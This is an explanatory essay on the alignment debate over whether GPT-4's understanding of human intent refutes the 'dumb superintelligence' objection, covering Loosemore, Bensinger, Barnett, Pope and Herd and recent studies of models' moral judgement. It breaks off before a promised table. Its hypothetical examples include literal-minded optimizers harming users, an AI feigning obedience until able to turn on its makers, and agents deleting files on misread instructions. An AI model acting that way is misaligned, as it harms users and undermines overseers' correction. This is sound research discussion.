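# The 2023 argument that GPT-4's grasp of human intent answers a classic case for AI risk

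## The objection before GPT-4 and the terms of the dispute

The dumb-superintelligence objection is a reply to one scenario for AI disaster, in which people give a very powerful machine a badly stated goal and the machine carries it out to the letter. According to the objection, this scenario contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what its makers wanted.

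The story's best-known advocates belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose staff by 2023 included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. In March of that year OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually answered requests as the user meant them, and several writers argued that the old fear was mistaken. Writers at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence (a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) to understand people, and that the hard part was making it care. Both sides were arguing over texts about ten years old that dealt with a quite different kind of machine.

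### Loosemore's objection

In 2012 Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI wrote in an FAQ that it might be easier for such a machine to rewire people's brains to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits the brains they have. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that learns to recognize smiling faces and, once it has the power, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because they score as smiles too. Bill Hibbard, a researcher, objected in 2006 that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

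Richard Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, named this complaint in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that was circulating by September 2013. He attacked the idea that a machine could outwit the whole human race and still think "make humans happy" is satisfied by an act that every human is protesting against. People's happiness depends a good deal on having a say in it, and a vast literature covers how confused people are about wanting happiness. Loosemore argued that a machine that could grasp none of this would not be intelligent in any working sense.

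He also asked what else such a machine would get wrong. To stop its operators from shutting it down, it would have to understand people at least as subtly as it would to see the problem with the dopamine drip, so he asked why it should pass every other test and fail this one. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) restated the objection as an inconsistency between two descriptions of the same machine. A longer version, which the IEET published, adds that if the machine ignores overwhelming evidence that it is wrong about the drip, it has probably ignored such evidence throughout its existence, and it is then hard to see how it became superintelligent.

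This is a good argument against a machine that has its facts wrong. A machine that believed people in jars were living as they had hoped to live would probably make equally gross mistakes elsewhere. MIRI's wording sometimes suggested such a machine. Muehlhauser's FAQ, for example, describes one "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that then goes awry. But the machine in that passage rewires people because that is the easier way to raise the quantity it maximizes. It can do so while correctly predicting what they would say if asked.

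### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger answered on 6 September 2013 with "The genie knows, but doesn't care", an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. It opens with someone who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the disaster cannot have happened, because the machine was neither too stupid to understand him nor too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate him. Bensinger's point was that the machine may have understood the wish but had no goal of granting it, an explanation the wisher overlooks.

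Bensinger argued that programmers cannot use a superintelligence's understanding of human values to write its goal, because they have to write the goal before the superintelligence exists. They begin with what he called a seed AI, a modest program that can improve its own code and so grow into something much more intelligent. When they write the seed's goal, their own understanding of human values is still poor and the seed's is poorer. By the time the grown system understands those values well, it is already acting on the earlier goal.

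Instructing the seed to adopt what people value once it is clever enough to work that out would not avoid this problem, because the instruction must also be written in code. The programmers would have to specify criteria for recognizing "what people value" using the same imperfect knowledge, and any error in those criteria would persist. The grown system's insight would not correct the error, because the system rewrites itself only when its present goal favours the rewrite, and a goal that omits the programmers' intentions gives it no reason to add them. It could predict in detail how horrified its programmers would be and still pursue the same goal.

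Bensinger did not think giving the command in English would help. The seed would first need to understand English, and a machine that can interpret "be good to us" may already need most of what it takes to know what is good for us. It would also have to carry out the command in the intended spirit, and he thought the "do" in "do what you're told" allowed many dangerous interpretations. If somebody found code that made a machine care reliably about its programmers' real intentions, he would count that as solving the original problem rather than avoiding it.

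He had other reasons to expect clever machines before well-directed ones. Far more people were working on making machines clever, and intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Intelligence can also grow from a clumsy start through feedback, but he found it hard to imagine a feedback loop that rewards a machine for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

Loosemore protested that this missed his argument. He wrote that he had never claimed a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. He was talking about the machine in MIRI's own stories, which sincerely pursues human happiness and sincerely concludes that the drip delivers it, and he thought that machine was incoherent. He has a case if the machine's goal is happiness as people ordinarily mean it, because the drip makes no sense as a way to achieve that. In Bensinger's account, though, the machine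 only ever had the goal that the programmers' code specified, and the drip may serve that goal very well. So they disagree largely because Loosemore assumed a machine that already has the right goal, while Bensinger thought the difficulty was giving it that goal.

Bensinger's essay claims that a superintelligence need not care what we meant. It also claims that nobody yet knows how to write down what it should care about. The two claims are easy to confuse. Matthew Barnett's 2023 reading of the essay, discussed under "What the earlier writers said was hard", concerns how much weight MIRI had put on the second.

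### A program with a written goal

Both men were arguing about a program that engineers write by hand. Loosemore did not think anyone would get a working mind that way, but he described the design clearly. The program's knowledge consists of statements about the world, and its goals are statements of the same kind, which it breaks down into smaller steps. It also contains a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and it acts so as to make the score as high as possible. Since it can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, it weights the score of each outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome given the action $a$, and takes the action with the highest total:

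$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose someone asks a household robot, "Please tidy the kitchen before my guests come at six." There are thirty objects on the counters, and the programmer has defined $U$ as minus the number still there at six o'clock. The robot estimates that putting the objects away where they belong has an 80% chance of leaving five and a 20% chance of leaving ten, for an expected score of $0.8\times(-5)+0.2\times(-10)=-6$. Sweeping everything into a bin bag leaves nothing on the counters and scores 0. The robot therefore uses the bin bag and throws everything out, including two passports.

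The robot could know everything relevant and still make the same choice. Its knowledge about people, including the near certainty that its owner will be furious, belongs in $P$. That knowledge affects the choice only if it bears on something $U$ counts, and $U$ counts objects on counters. This is a small-scale version of Bensinger's genie. It also shows why a bad function can look fine for a long time. A robot that can only carry things to the cupboards will do a decent job with this $U$, but problems start when it has more options. *Optimization pressure* is the usual term for how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score well.

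The natural repair is to subtract a large penalty if the owner complains, but a capable enough robot can also score well by preventing the complaint. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay that Bensinger's follows up, illustrates this with an imaginary wish-granting device that has a Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses the button gets a huge negative score. The device selects a future in which a burning beam kills the user as he reaches for it.

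Loosemore had an answer to this type of example. Yudkowsky had supposed that a machine meant to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first, and argued that the designers could simply rank consultation above efficiency. He is right that a rule blocking all action until the owner agrees works differently from a penalty. But the programmer must still define, in terms the robot can apply, when the owner has agreed freely and with a fair idea of the plan, and this looks about as hard to define as "tidy".

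*Value specification*, or value identification, means producing a usable function whose scores for outcomes match human judgement. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm discussed the proposal to program a machine to want what we want before it grows beyond our control, and worried that what we want is difficult to specify. Behind that worry is the *complexity of value* thesis, which holds that what people care about has no short description. Someone tidying a kitchen, for example, should throw out the eggshells but leave the passports, the child's drawing, and probably the half-finished jigsaw, unless the guests will need the table. They should also let the burnt pan soak and avoid waking the baby. Each of these is obvious to anyone who lives in the house, but no short rule generates the whole list.

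The thesis is about the length of the description. A long description is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to type it all in, but less clearly one for a system that learns from examples.

### A machine that learns from text

GPT-4 is a system of that sort. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and its behaviour comes from two phases of training rather than from a utility function that someone wrote.

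In the longer phase, pretraining, the network receives text from an enormous collection and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by assigning a probability to every possible token. Training then adjusts the network's values to raise the probability of the token that actually came next; formally, it lowers $-\log p$ of that token, averaged over the collection. Some of the text will be about people who threw out the wrong things while tidying. A network predicts such a story better if something in it captures that people keep passports and mind losing them. So pretraining can build up a great deal of information about what people want without anyone setting out to specify it.

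A purely pretrained network continues text, however, and does not reliably do as it is asked. The request about the kitchen might get a further line of the same note, perhaps a reminder about the oven. Developers therefore tune it. They usually show it examples of good answers first, and then have people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

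$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. This produces a fair amount of *intent-following*, which means doing what the user meant when that differs from what they literally said. Someone who asks a tuned model how to clear the counters by six will probably be told to put any documents somewhere safe, even though they didn't mention documents.

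Two of Bensinger's assumptions fit this process badly. His seed had to receive its goal before it could understand people, but a language model gains most of its understanding of human meaning in pretraining, before tuning starts. Tuning on ratings is also at least a rough version of the feedback loop he found hard to imagine, though it rewards the answers raters prefer, which may not be correct.

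The goal can go wrong at two separate points in training. *Outer alignment* means choosing a training goal that captures what people want. Suppose a company trains its kitchen robot this way, with raters who judge photographs of the finished room. A photograph of bare counters looks the same whether the passports are in a drawer or in the bin, so the training goal itself is faulty. *Inner alignment* means getting the trained system to pursue the chosen goal rather than another one. Suppose the raters instead watch the robot work and score it correctly, but the counters in the training kitchens never hold anything worth keeping. "Put things where the owner would want them" and "leave the counters bare" then earn the same scores throughout. The robot could learn either goal, and its owner might find out which only when something worth keeping, such as a passport, is left on the counter.

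This distinction hardly arises for the hand-built program, which maximizes whatever function is in its code. A programmer who had the right function could make the machine care about the right things by typing it in, so in 2013 Bensinger could treat the two jobs as nearly one. A trained network has no line of code where the function would go, and developers can influence what it pursues only through the examples and scores they train it on.

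## The 2023 argument, step by step

Critics used GPT-4 against MIRI in at least three ways, and many of the disputes that followed came from people answering a different argument from the one being made. In the popular version, risk writers had predicted that AI would not understand people, GPT-4 does understand them, and so the writers were wrong. Matthew Barnett, a long-standing participant in LessWrong's discussions of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), argued more narrowly that MIRI had expected it to be very hard to specify a function that matches human judgement, and that GPT-4 nearly provides one. The behavioural version, which doesn't depend on such a function, is that language models do what their users mean, which a machine pursuing a goal to the letter would not do.

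### The popular version

Barnett posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong on 5 October 2023. It opens with what he calls a rough caricature of the debate. In this version, critics cite *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story in which a wish-granting device throws the user's mother out of a building instead of carrying her to safety. They take the story to mean that giving a machine common sense would be very hard, and argue that MIRI should change its mind because language models acquired common sense fairly easily. The MIRI side replies that the problem was always making an AI care. They say that pointing an AI at any chosen goal is about 99% of the work, and choosing the right values is the last 1%.

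The popular version of the argument is wrong to claim that MIRI expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. The genie Bensinger described in 2013 understands the wish perfectly well, and Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected AI to lack this understanding. He later added a notice at the top of his post asking readers, above all, not to take away the popular version.

The critics were right about timing. Barnett quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted language ability at GPT-4's level so early, before AI could match people at science in general. Barnett guesses that this explains part of the old pessimism. If a machine learns to understand language only just before it becomes dangerous, that ability comes too late to help anyone align it.

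### Barnett's version

Someone can fail to follow an instruction for two reasons. The instruction may not capture what the speaker wants, or the listener may not want to obey it. A cleaner who throws out the passports may have had a bad note to work from, or may have had a perfectly good note and not cared. Barnett thought MIRI had expected both kinds of failure from AI, and that by 2023 its members were talking as if they had only ever worried about the second. In numbered form, his argument runs:

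1. MIRI's writers held that it would be hard to specify an explicit function that matches human judgement, and separately hard to get an AI to care about maximizing it.
2. The function only had to be about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.
3. GPT-4 tells good outcomes from bad ones with an accuracy approaching an average person's.
4. People can get those judgements simply by asking, so GPT-4 or a successor can serve as the function.
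5. Having the function removes part of the difficulty of alignment, even if nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about it.

Conclusion: value specification is easier than MIRI made it out to be, and MIRI should therefore think alignment easier than it used to.

Barnett supports premise 1 with quotations from MIRI's talks and papers, though the quotations need checking against their context. He also argues from the complexity of value thesis. In a first version of the argument, posted in April 2023, he asked why MIRI had emphasized complexity so much if it never expected value specification to be hard. He concluded that the thesis shows only that an AI must learn human values, because nobody can type them in. That rules out very naive approaches but does little to show how hard alignment is for systems that learn.

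A commenter on the April remarks challenged Premise 2 almost at once. The commenter accepted that GPT-4 judges well in familiar situations, but doubted that its judgement would extend to what kind of utopia a superintelligence should build. The commenter cited Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has nearly all human values except boredom and replays one optimized experience forever. Barnett called this moving the goalposts, since hardly any human could design the utopia either. He added that nobody needs an AI to build one immediately. In his view, common-sense morality already forbids doing anything drastic and irreversible, and an AI that followed it would work out the next steps with people.

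Barnett's point about caution is the better of his replies because it gives a reason why ordinary human judgement might be good enough. But it assumes that the judgement stays sound when a powerful system searches for outcomes that score well, and his evidence came from people asking GPT-4 ordinary questions.

He qualified premise 3. In April he thought GPT-4 was probably not yet at human level in ethical judgement, but he expected a successor to get there before long. In October he wrote that GPT-4 was probably "on a path towards an adequate solution", where adequate means about as good as humans, and that it gave its judgements only in text. The function he had in mind was a later model that could also take in images and other kinds of input. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that near-future systems would tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people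 do.

### Why the function has to be legible

Readers most often misunderstood premise 4, because a usable function and a machine that understands people sound like the same thing. Barnett's October post distinguishes them by what a person can do with each. A machine that understands human values may lie or stay silent when someone asks it about an outcome, in which case its understanding doesn't help people score outcomes. A solution to value specification gives people a score they can read and use.

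The commenter who raised the question of utopia had also pictured a model's knowledge of human values as 4,000 unlabelled nodes among a trillion. If nobody can find those nodes, their existence does not help anyone connect them to the system's motivation. Barnett answered that nobody needs to find them, because anyone can ask GPT-4 in plain language what to do and usually get good advice.

The kitchen robot, which binned the passports because its programmer had only counted objects on the counters, shows what this would buy. Suppose the programmer replaces the count with a question to a language model: how good is this outcome for the owner, from 0 to 100? The model might give 85 to a kitchen with five things still out and the rest put away, 70 to one with ten still out, and 2 to bare counters with two passports in the rubbish. With the same probabilities as before, careful tidying now has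 an expected score of

$$0.8\times 85+0.2\times 70=82$$

against 2 for the bin bag. The programmer never had to write a rule about passports.

This is roughly how Barnett defends premise 5. In a 2024 comment, he argued that such a function turns the hard problem of getting an AI to care about something complex into the easier one of getting it to care about one particular function. The function may be very complicated, but the instruction to consult it is short. A commenter on the October post summarized Barnett's position as a piece of code that queries GPT about what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

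The example favors Barnett's argument because the robot is a hand-built program with a place for the function, and a trained network has no such place. Developers could still use the model's ratings as scores in training, but then they face the inner alignment problem.

The example also assumes that GPT-4's ratings can be trusted. People trust its verdict on the passports because they can compare it with their own. They couldn't do this for a plan too complicated for anyone to assess, and Barnett's own worry about a machine that lies would then apply to the model giving the ratings. So GPT-4 satisfies premise 4 best in the cases that people can most easily judge without its help.

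### What Barnett did not claim

In the October post, Barnett wrote that GPT-4 may not care about maximizing human value, and that its ability to identify good outcomes would not make another AI care about them. He added in the comments that he did not think anyone had solved inner alignment, which he called the part that seemed hard. He thought a complete solution would probably require researchers to learn to read a network's internal workings, and he did not believe they were close to doing so. He also did not claim that GPT-4 had completely solved value specification.

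These disclaimers leave a modest conclusion. If specification was only ever 1% of the problem, as MIRI's side says in Barnett's caricature, then even a perfect solution to it leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved. The importance of his conclusion therefore depends on how much of the difficulty MIRI had attributed to specification, which is why he spent so much of the post on old texts. He did not think it important in itself whether MIRI had been wrong ten years earlier, and said that its current arguments mattered far more. But he wanted people to acknowledge when the evidence had changed.

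### The behavioural version

Barnett made his case harder to follow by putting a second argument into the same post. In April he had relied on GPT-4's ability to tell good outcomes from bad. By October he was also stressing that GPT-4 carries out instructions as the user intended them. This is a different sort of evidence, because a system could rate outcomes very well without doing anything anyone wanted. A system that does what its user means has both worked out the intention and acted on it, at least on that occasion. The objection "It knows but doesn't care" is therefore a good answer to the popular version of the argument, but not to the one about following instructions.

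By mid-2024 Barnett was complaining that he kept having the same conversation. He would say that models follow people's intentions, and the other person would reply that MIRI had never doubted that AI would understand those intentions. When he explained that he meant behaviour, he would get the same reply.

A year after the October post, he stood by its content but thought he had worded it carelessly and had been wrong to answer MIRI within MIRI's own framing of the problem. He agreed with Seth Herd, another LessWrong writer, who had called the post important but badly executed. Herd also thought its confrontational tone was probably why the discussion made so little progress.

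Barnett's restatement drops the function almost entirely. He writes that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly believed that developers would give a general AI a specific goal and that the AI would follow it exactly, even where it differed slightly from what the developers meant. People usually imagined the goal as a utility function in code, but sometimes as an English sentence such as "make as many paperclips as you can", which the AI would take far too literally. He considers language models general AIs, and they don't behave like that. He concludes that the worry about AIs following goals rigidly was misguided, at least for current models.

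This is easier to defend than the October argument, since anyone can watch a model handle a loosely worded request. Its claim about the past is harder to check, because "a common belief on LessWrong" is vaguer than a talk by a named person.

The best reply to the argument accepts that GPT-4 behaves as Barnett describes. One commenter told him that people worried about AI had always expected systems to obey while they were too weak to seize power, and cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which AI seems safer and safer until it turns on its makers. Barnett objected that current models are not biding their time. The commenter answered that the risk doesn't require them to be. A model might sincerely try to help but have values slightly different from ours, and the difference might start to matter only once the model became much more capable.

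Barnett granted that this was plausible. He was arguing for a significant shift towards thinking alignment is easier, and did not claim that anyone had solved it for systems of unlimited intelligence. He also predicted that over the next few years models would become much better at pursuing goals on their own but would remain about as corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown) as they were, at least up to ten to a thousand times the computing power.

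Another objection is that the good behaviour may be specific to one way of building AI. *Foom & Doom 2*, a LessWrong essay from June 2025, predicts that the old literal-minded failures will return in the next type of AI. Its author expects those systems to learn mainly by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. If that is right, Barnett has described language models correctly but cannot extend his conclusion to whatever replaces them.

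### The cleaning robot

Barnett also proposed a test of whether his critics would change their minds. He took a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov as typical of its time. The post describes a household robot that breaks things while cleaning because its reward function leaves out people's preference for unbroken things. It sets aside the problem of robots facing conditions unlike those in training.

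Barnett asked readers to suppose that somebody builds a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleans a room as its user intends. It breaks no vases, respects every basic moral norm, lets people switch it off and finishes in a reasonable time. The natural conclusion would be that the robot solves a substantial part of what the blog post called the problem. He predicted that a large share of LessWrong's users, perhaps most, would instead say they had never thought this part was hard.

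Someone replied that people had said so in advance. A commenter had earlier warned that methods like one for stopping robots from breaking vases might work for housecleaning robots but fail for a superintelligence, and might make matters worse. Barnett read the warning more narrowly, as an objection to methods that stop working at higher levels of intelligence. He thought any method that got a robot to behave this well in many homes would probably keep working somewhat beyond human level. Another commenter warned against reading too much into posts aimed at machine-learning researchers, who had little patience for talk of superintelligence.

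The test is fair to people who described the household robot as the problem without indicating that it was only an illustration. It is less fair to MIRI, which did not write the blog post, and Barnett admitted that he had generalized broadly about alignment researchers.

### Pope and Herd on getting from knowledge to motive

Barnett left open how an AI might come to care about what it knows. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at around 5%, had already discussed that question in March 2023, in a long reply to Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast. In the interview, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with our basic notions of morality. His example of a hard task was getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cells without destroying the world as a side effect.

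Pope thought this got the difficulty backwards for networks that learn from data. How easily developers can instil a tendency depends roughly on how many examples of it they have, and they have vast numbers of examples of people acting on human values but practically none of anyone duplicating a strawberry. If so, a complicated set of values may be easier to train into a network than a simple but unfamiliar goal, and the length of a goal's description matters much less than MIRI's thesis suggests.

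Yudkowsky often cites evolution as a training process that failed to instil its goal, since natural selection favours passing on genes, yet people use contraception. Pope replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for caring about it. He argued that a modern AI will already have some concept of human values during training, and that training adjusts its thinking directly, whereas evolution could only adjust the genes that shape how a brain learns.

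This is a reason to think training can reach the right concept. It is weaker evidence that training will settle on that concept rather than another that earns the same rewards. The robot had this problem because its training kitchens never had anything worth keeping on the counters. Pope advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions. He conceded that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

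Herd addressed the same gap but started from the dumb-superintelligence objection. He posted *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* on 18 October 2023, two weeks after Barnett's post, in reply to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In the Munk debate on AI risk, Mitchell had considered a machine that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans as the source of the carbon. She dismissed the example on the same grounds as Loosemore.

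Like Bensinger, he rejects the inference that a machine which understands a request will want to carry it out. But he grants that people can use a machine's understanding to align it if they can stop its training partway. Early writers had ruled this out because they expected AI to improve so fast and unpredictably that its goals would have to be set before it learned anything, as with Bensinger's seed. Deep networks learn at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level, so developers can probably pause training when a network knows a good deal about human values but is not yet dangerous, and use that knowledge to set its goals.

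Herd gave three examples of how this might work. The first, tuning on human ratings, already does it to some extent, and developers used it on GPT-4. A limited set of judgements generalizes well because the network has many concepts that the judgements can pick out. He did not think this promising by itself. He had more hope for agents built on language models, whose developers would write top-level goals in plain language and rely on the model to interpret them sensibly. The third, a plan from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is for a system with a separate component that judges how desirable things are. Developers would get the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, then connect whatever is active at that moment to the judging component, so that the concept becomes what the system values most.

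Herd expected these methods to produce only a loose alignment, and only in situations like those in training. Someone still has to choose the goal statements wisely, and Herd left open whether the goals would last if the system kept learning or began to modify itself. His argument therefore makes Mitchell's objection conditional, in that a machine's understanding helps if it develops early enough for people to use it in setting the machine's goals, and if those goals last.

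Premises 1 and 2 are claims about old texts, and "What the earlier writers said was hard" gives the evidence for them. Premise 3 depends on the tests of models' judgement in "How well language models judge values and follow intent". "Why learning what people want differs from wanting it" covers MIRI's answer to the hope that training can turn knowledge into motive, and "Whether a model that can state human values makes alignment easier" covers premises 4 and 5. The behavioural version has to account for the examples in "Cases where models knew the instruction and broke it". "Whether today's good behaviour predicts that of stronger systems" discusses Barnett's forecast about corrigibility.

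## How well language models judge values and follow intent

Barnett's evidence in 2023 that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad was mostly that it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Even older models had some human patterns of judgement. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models, like people, were more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several when the killing was up close. Researchers have since compared much newer models with people on a larger scale. The models do very well on cases where most people agree. The results are harder to interpret where people are divided, and models often make mistakes when they have to act on incomplete instructions.

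### Cases where most people agree

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict what people consider appropriate. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings were as close to the averages. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each of which was more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

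The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because the models had to guess the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who knows that most Americans disapprove of bringing a dog into church, but doesn't mind it personally, will give a high rating and count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. This is probably true of belching at a job interview, but I expect it is less true of praying aloud on a bus.

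They agree that a better test would give people the same guessing task. Until someone runs that test, it is safe to conclude that these models know the American consensus very well, but not that they know it better than Americans do.

GPT-4.5 made some odd mistakes. It rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. It also underrated mumbling at the movies, which is the considerate way to talk there. The newer models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, so a second model would often miss the error.

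Barnett had moral judgement in mind as well as manners. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested models' moral judgement on 500 short cases from ETHICS, a public collection from 2020. The cases cover whether an action is wrong, whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, whether an expectation is fair, which of two options leaves people better off, and whether someone's conduct shows a given trait. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of cases, and any two annotators agreed with each other on 88%.

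Those figures look equal, but a majority of three is an easier target than a single annotator. With three votes and two possible answers, the annotators either agree unanimously or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. If $u$ is the share of unanimous cases, then

$$u+\tfrac{1}{3}(1-u)=0.881$$

and $u$ is about 0.82. An annotator therefore sided with the majority in roughly $0.82+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.18=0.94$ of cases, helped by the fact that their own vote counted towards it. A fourth person voting separately would probably land somewhere between 88% and 94%. That makes the models about as good as one more annotator, or a few points worse.

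The hundred cases about which of two options is better for people overall are the closest to Barnett's premise. Claude and ChatGPT matched the majority on 92% of these and Gemini on 88%.

Machidon and colleagues focused more on the reasons for moral judgments than on the verdicts. Each person or model that judged an action wrong also had to say which of ten principles the action violated, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of principles on both by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, which they take as evidence that a model can agree with people while relying on different moral grounds. But it was only 0.42 between two people, so people who reach the same verdict often disagree about the reason too. With five annotators in all, it is hard to conclude much from the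 difference between the two figures.

*MoReBench* (2025) grades the moral reasoning itself, using over 23,000 criteria that people wrote for 1,000 scenarios. It found that leading models had shortcomings that were hard to predict from their size or their scores on other reasoning tests, so a model that does well at mathematics may still reason poorly about a moral problem.

Models may also have seen the cases and answers from old test sets in training. ETHICS, for example, has been online for years. Collecting new votes only partly fixes this, since new annotators will mostly agree with the old labels. Wording also matters. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the option labels were switched from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about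 models' moral judgements did not hold up. Barnett wanted a function that people could put into a machine, and one whose scores depend on how the options are labelled is unsuitable.

### Cases on which people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) took its dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. To keep out anything the models might have memorized, the researchers used only posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o-mini retell each one, and threw out every retelling that the model still linked to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts, with about 32 human verdicts each. The researchers asked ten models for the same number of verdicts and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from models and humans.

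This share differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average for the best single models, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini. The models did well when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap grew to 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgement only where consensus is high.

This is partly a result of the way error was measured. A judge who always gives the majority's verdict is off by 5 points when 95% of people hold that view, and by 45 when 55% do. The dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, so this judge would be off by about 25 points on average, the same as the GPT models. An ordinary person would do no better, because someone who answers the same question 32 times will usually give the same answer. The study therefore shows that a model is a poor substitute for a crowd, but not that it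 judges worse than a single person. The models also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all those they mentioned, against 35% for people's ten.

Overconfidence seems to me the more serious problem for Barnett's argument.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 and GPT models were confident about cases on which people hesitate. People scored 0.6 on a measure of how many judgements fall near the undecided middle, while these models scored 0.2 or less. Barnett had argued that an AI with common-sense morality would avoid drastic steps and work things out with people, but it can do that only if it recognizes when a question is open.

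*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing with the average human rating. The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people. But they judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity more leniently, a pattern that moral foundations researchers associate with political liberals.

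The "average person" also depends on the country. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) extended the American study to 90 societies, using a survey in which more than 25,000 people rated 150 everyday scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the actual ratings did. The models were also bad at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

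The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ over kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language helped a little. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Those estimates were not especially accurate, since between 3 and 23 other societies had real norms closer to the models' default answers than America's were.

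Most survey respondents were students, and nobody tested ordinary people on the same task. They might do worse than the model, since few Americans could say how Algerians and Saudis differ in their views on laughing in a library. But companies offer the same model to users everywhere, so its errors about other countries matter more than one American's.

### Acting on incomplete instructions

When a chatbot misunderstands a vague question, the user can correct it. An agent, a language model that can use tools to carry out a series of actions, may act on the misunderstanding before the user can correct it, for example by deleting files. Several tests from 2026 measure what agents do when an instruction leaves out something important.

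*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a study from the company Labelbox, tests models on 205 simulated phone tasks. Each request leaves out requirements that the user would take for granted. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose current projects or files that have no backup. GPT-5.2-pro did best of 16 models, but met every requirement in only 48.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 39.5%. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%.

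These scores are weak evidence of how often agents misread everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, did not let agents ask questions, and reported no human score. Agents also failed a task if they missed a single requirement, and GPT-5.2-pro met 73% of the requirements in an average task.

Agents often failed because they acted without checking available information, such as the user's calendar or the current settings. In a test of moral judgement, the description gives the model the relevant facts. If it mentions that a deleted file was the only copy, almost any model will call the outcome bad. An agent has to find out whether there is another copy before it deletes the file, and knowing that people hate losing their work doesn't help if it never checks. This is one reason a model that judges described outcomes well may still plan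 badly.

Checking doesn't help when only the user has the missing information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete, then let some agents ask a simulated user questions. The table gives the percentage of tool-use tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

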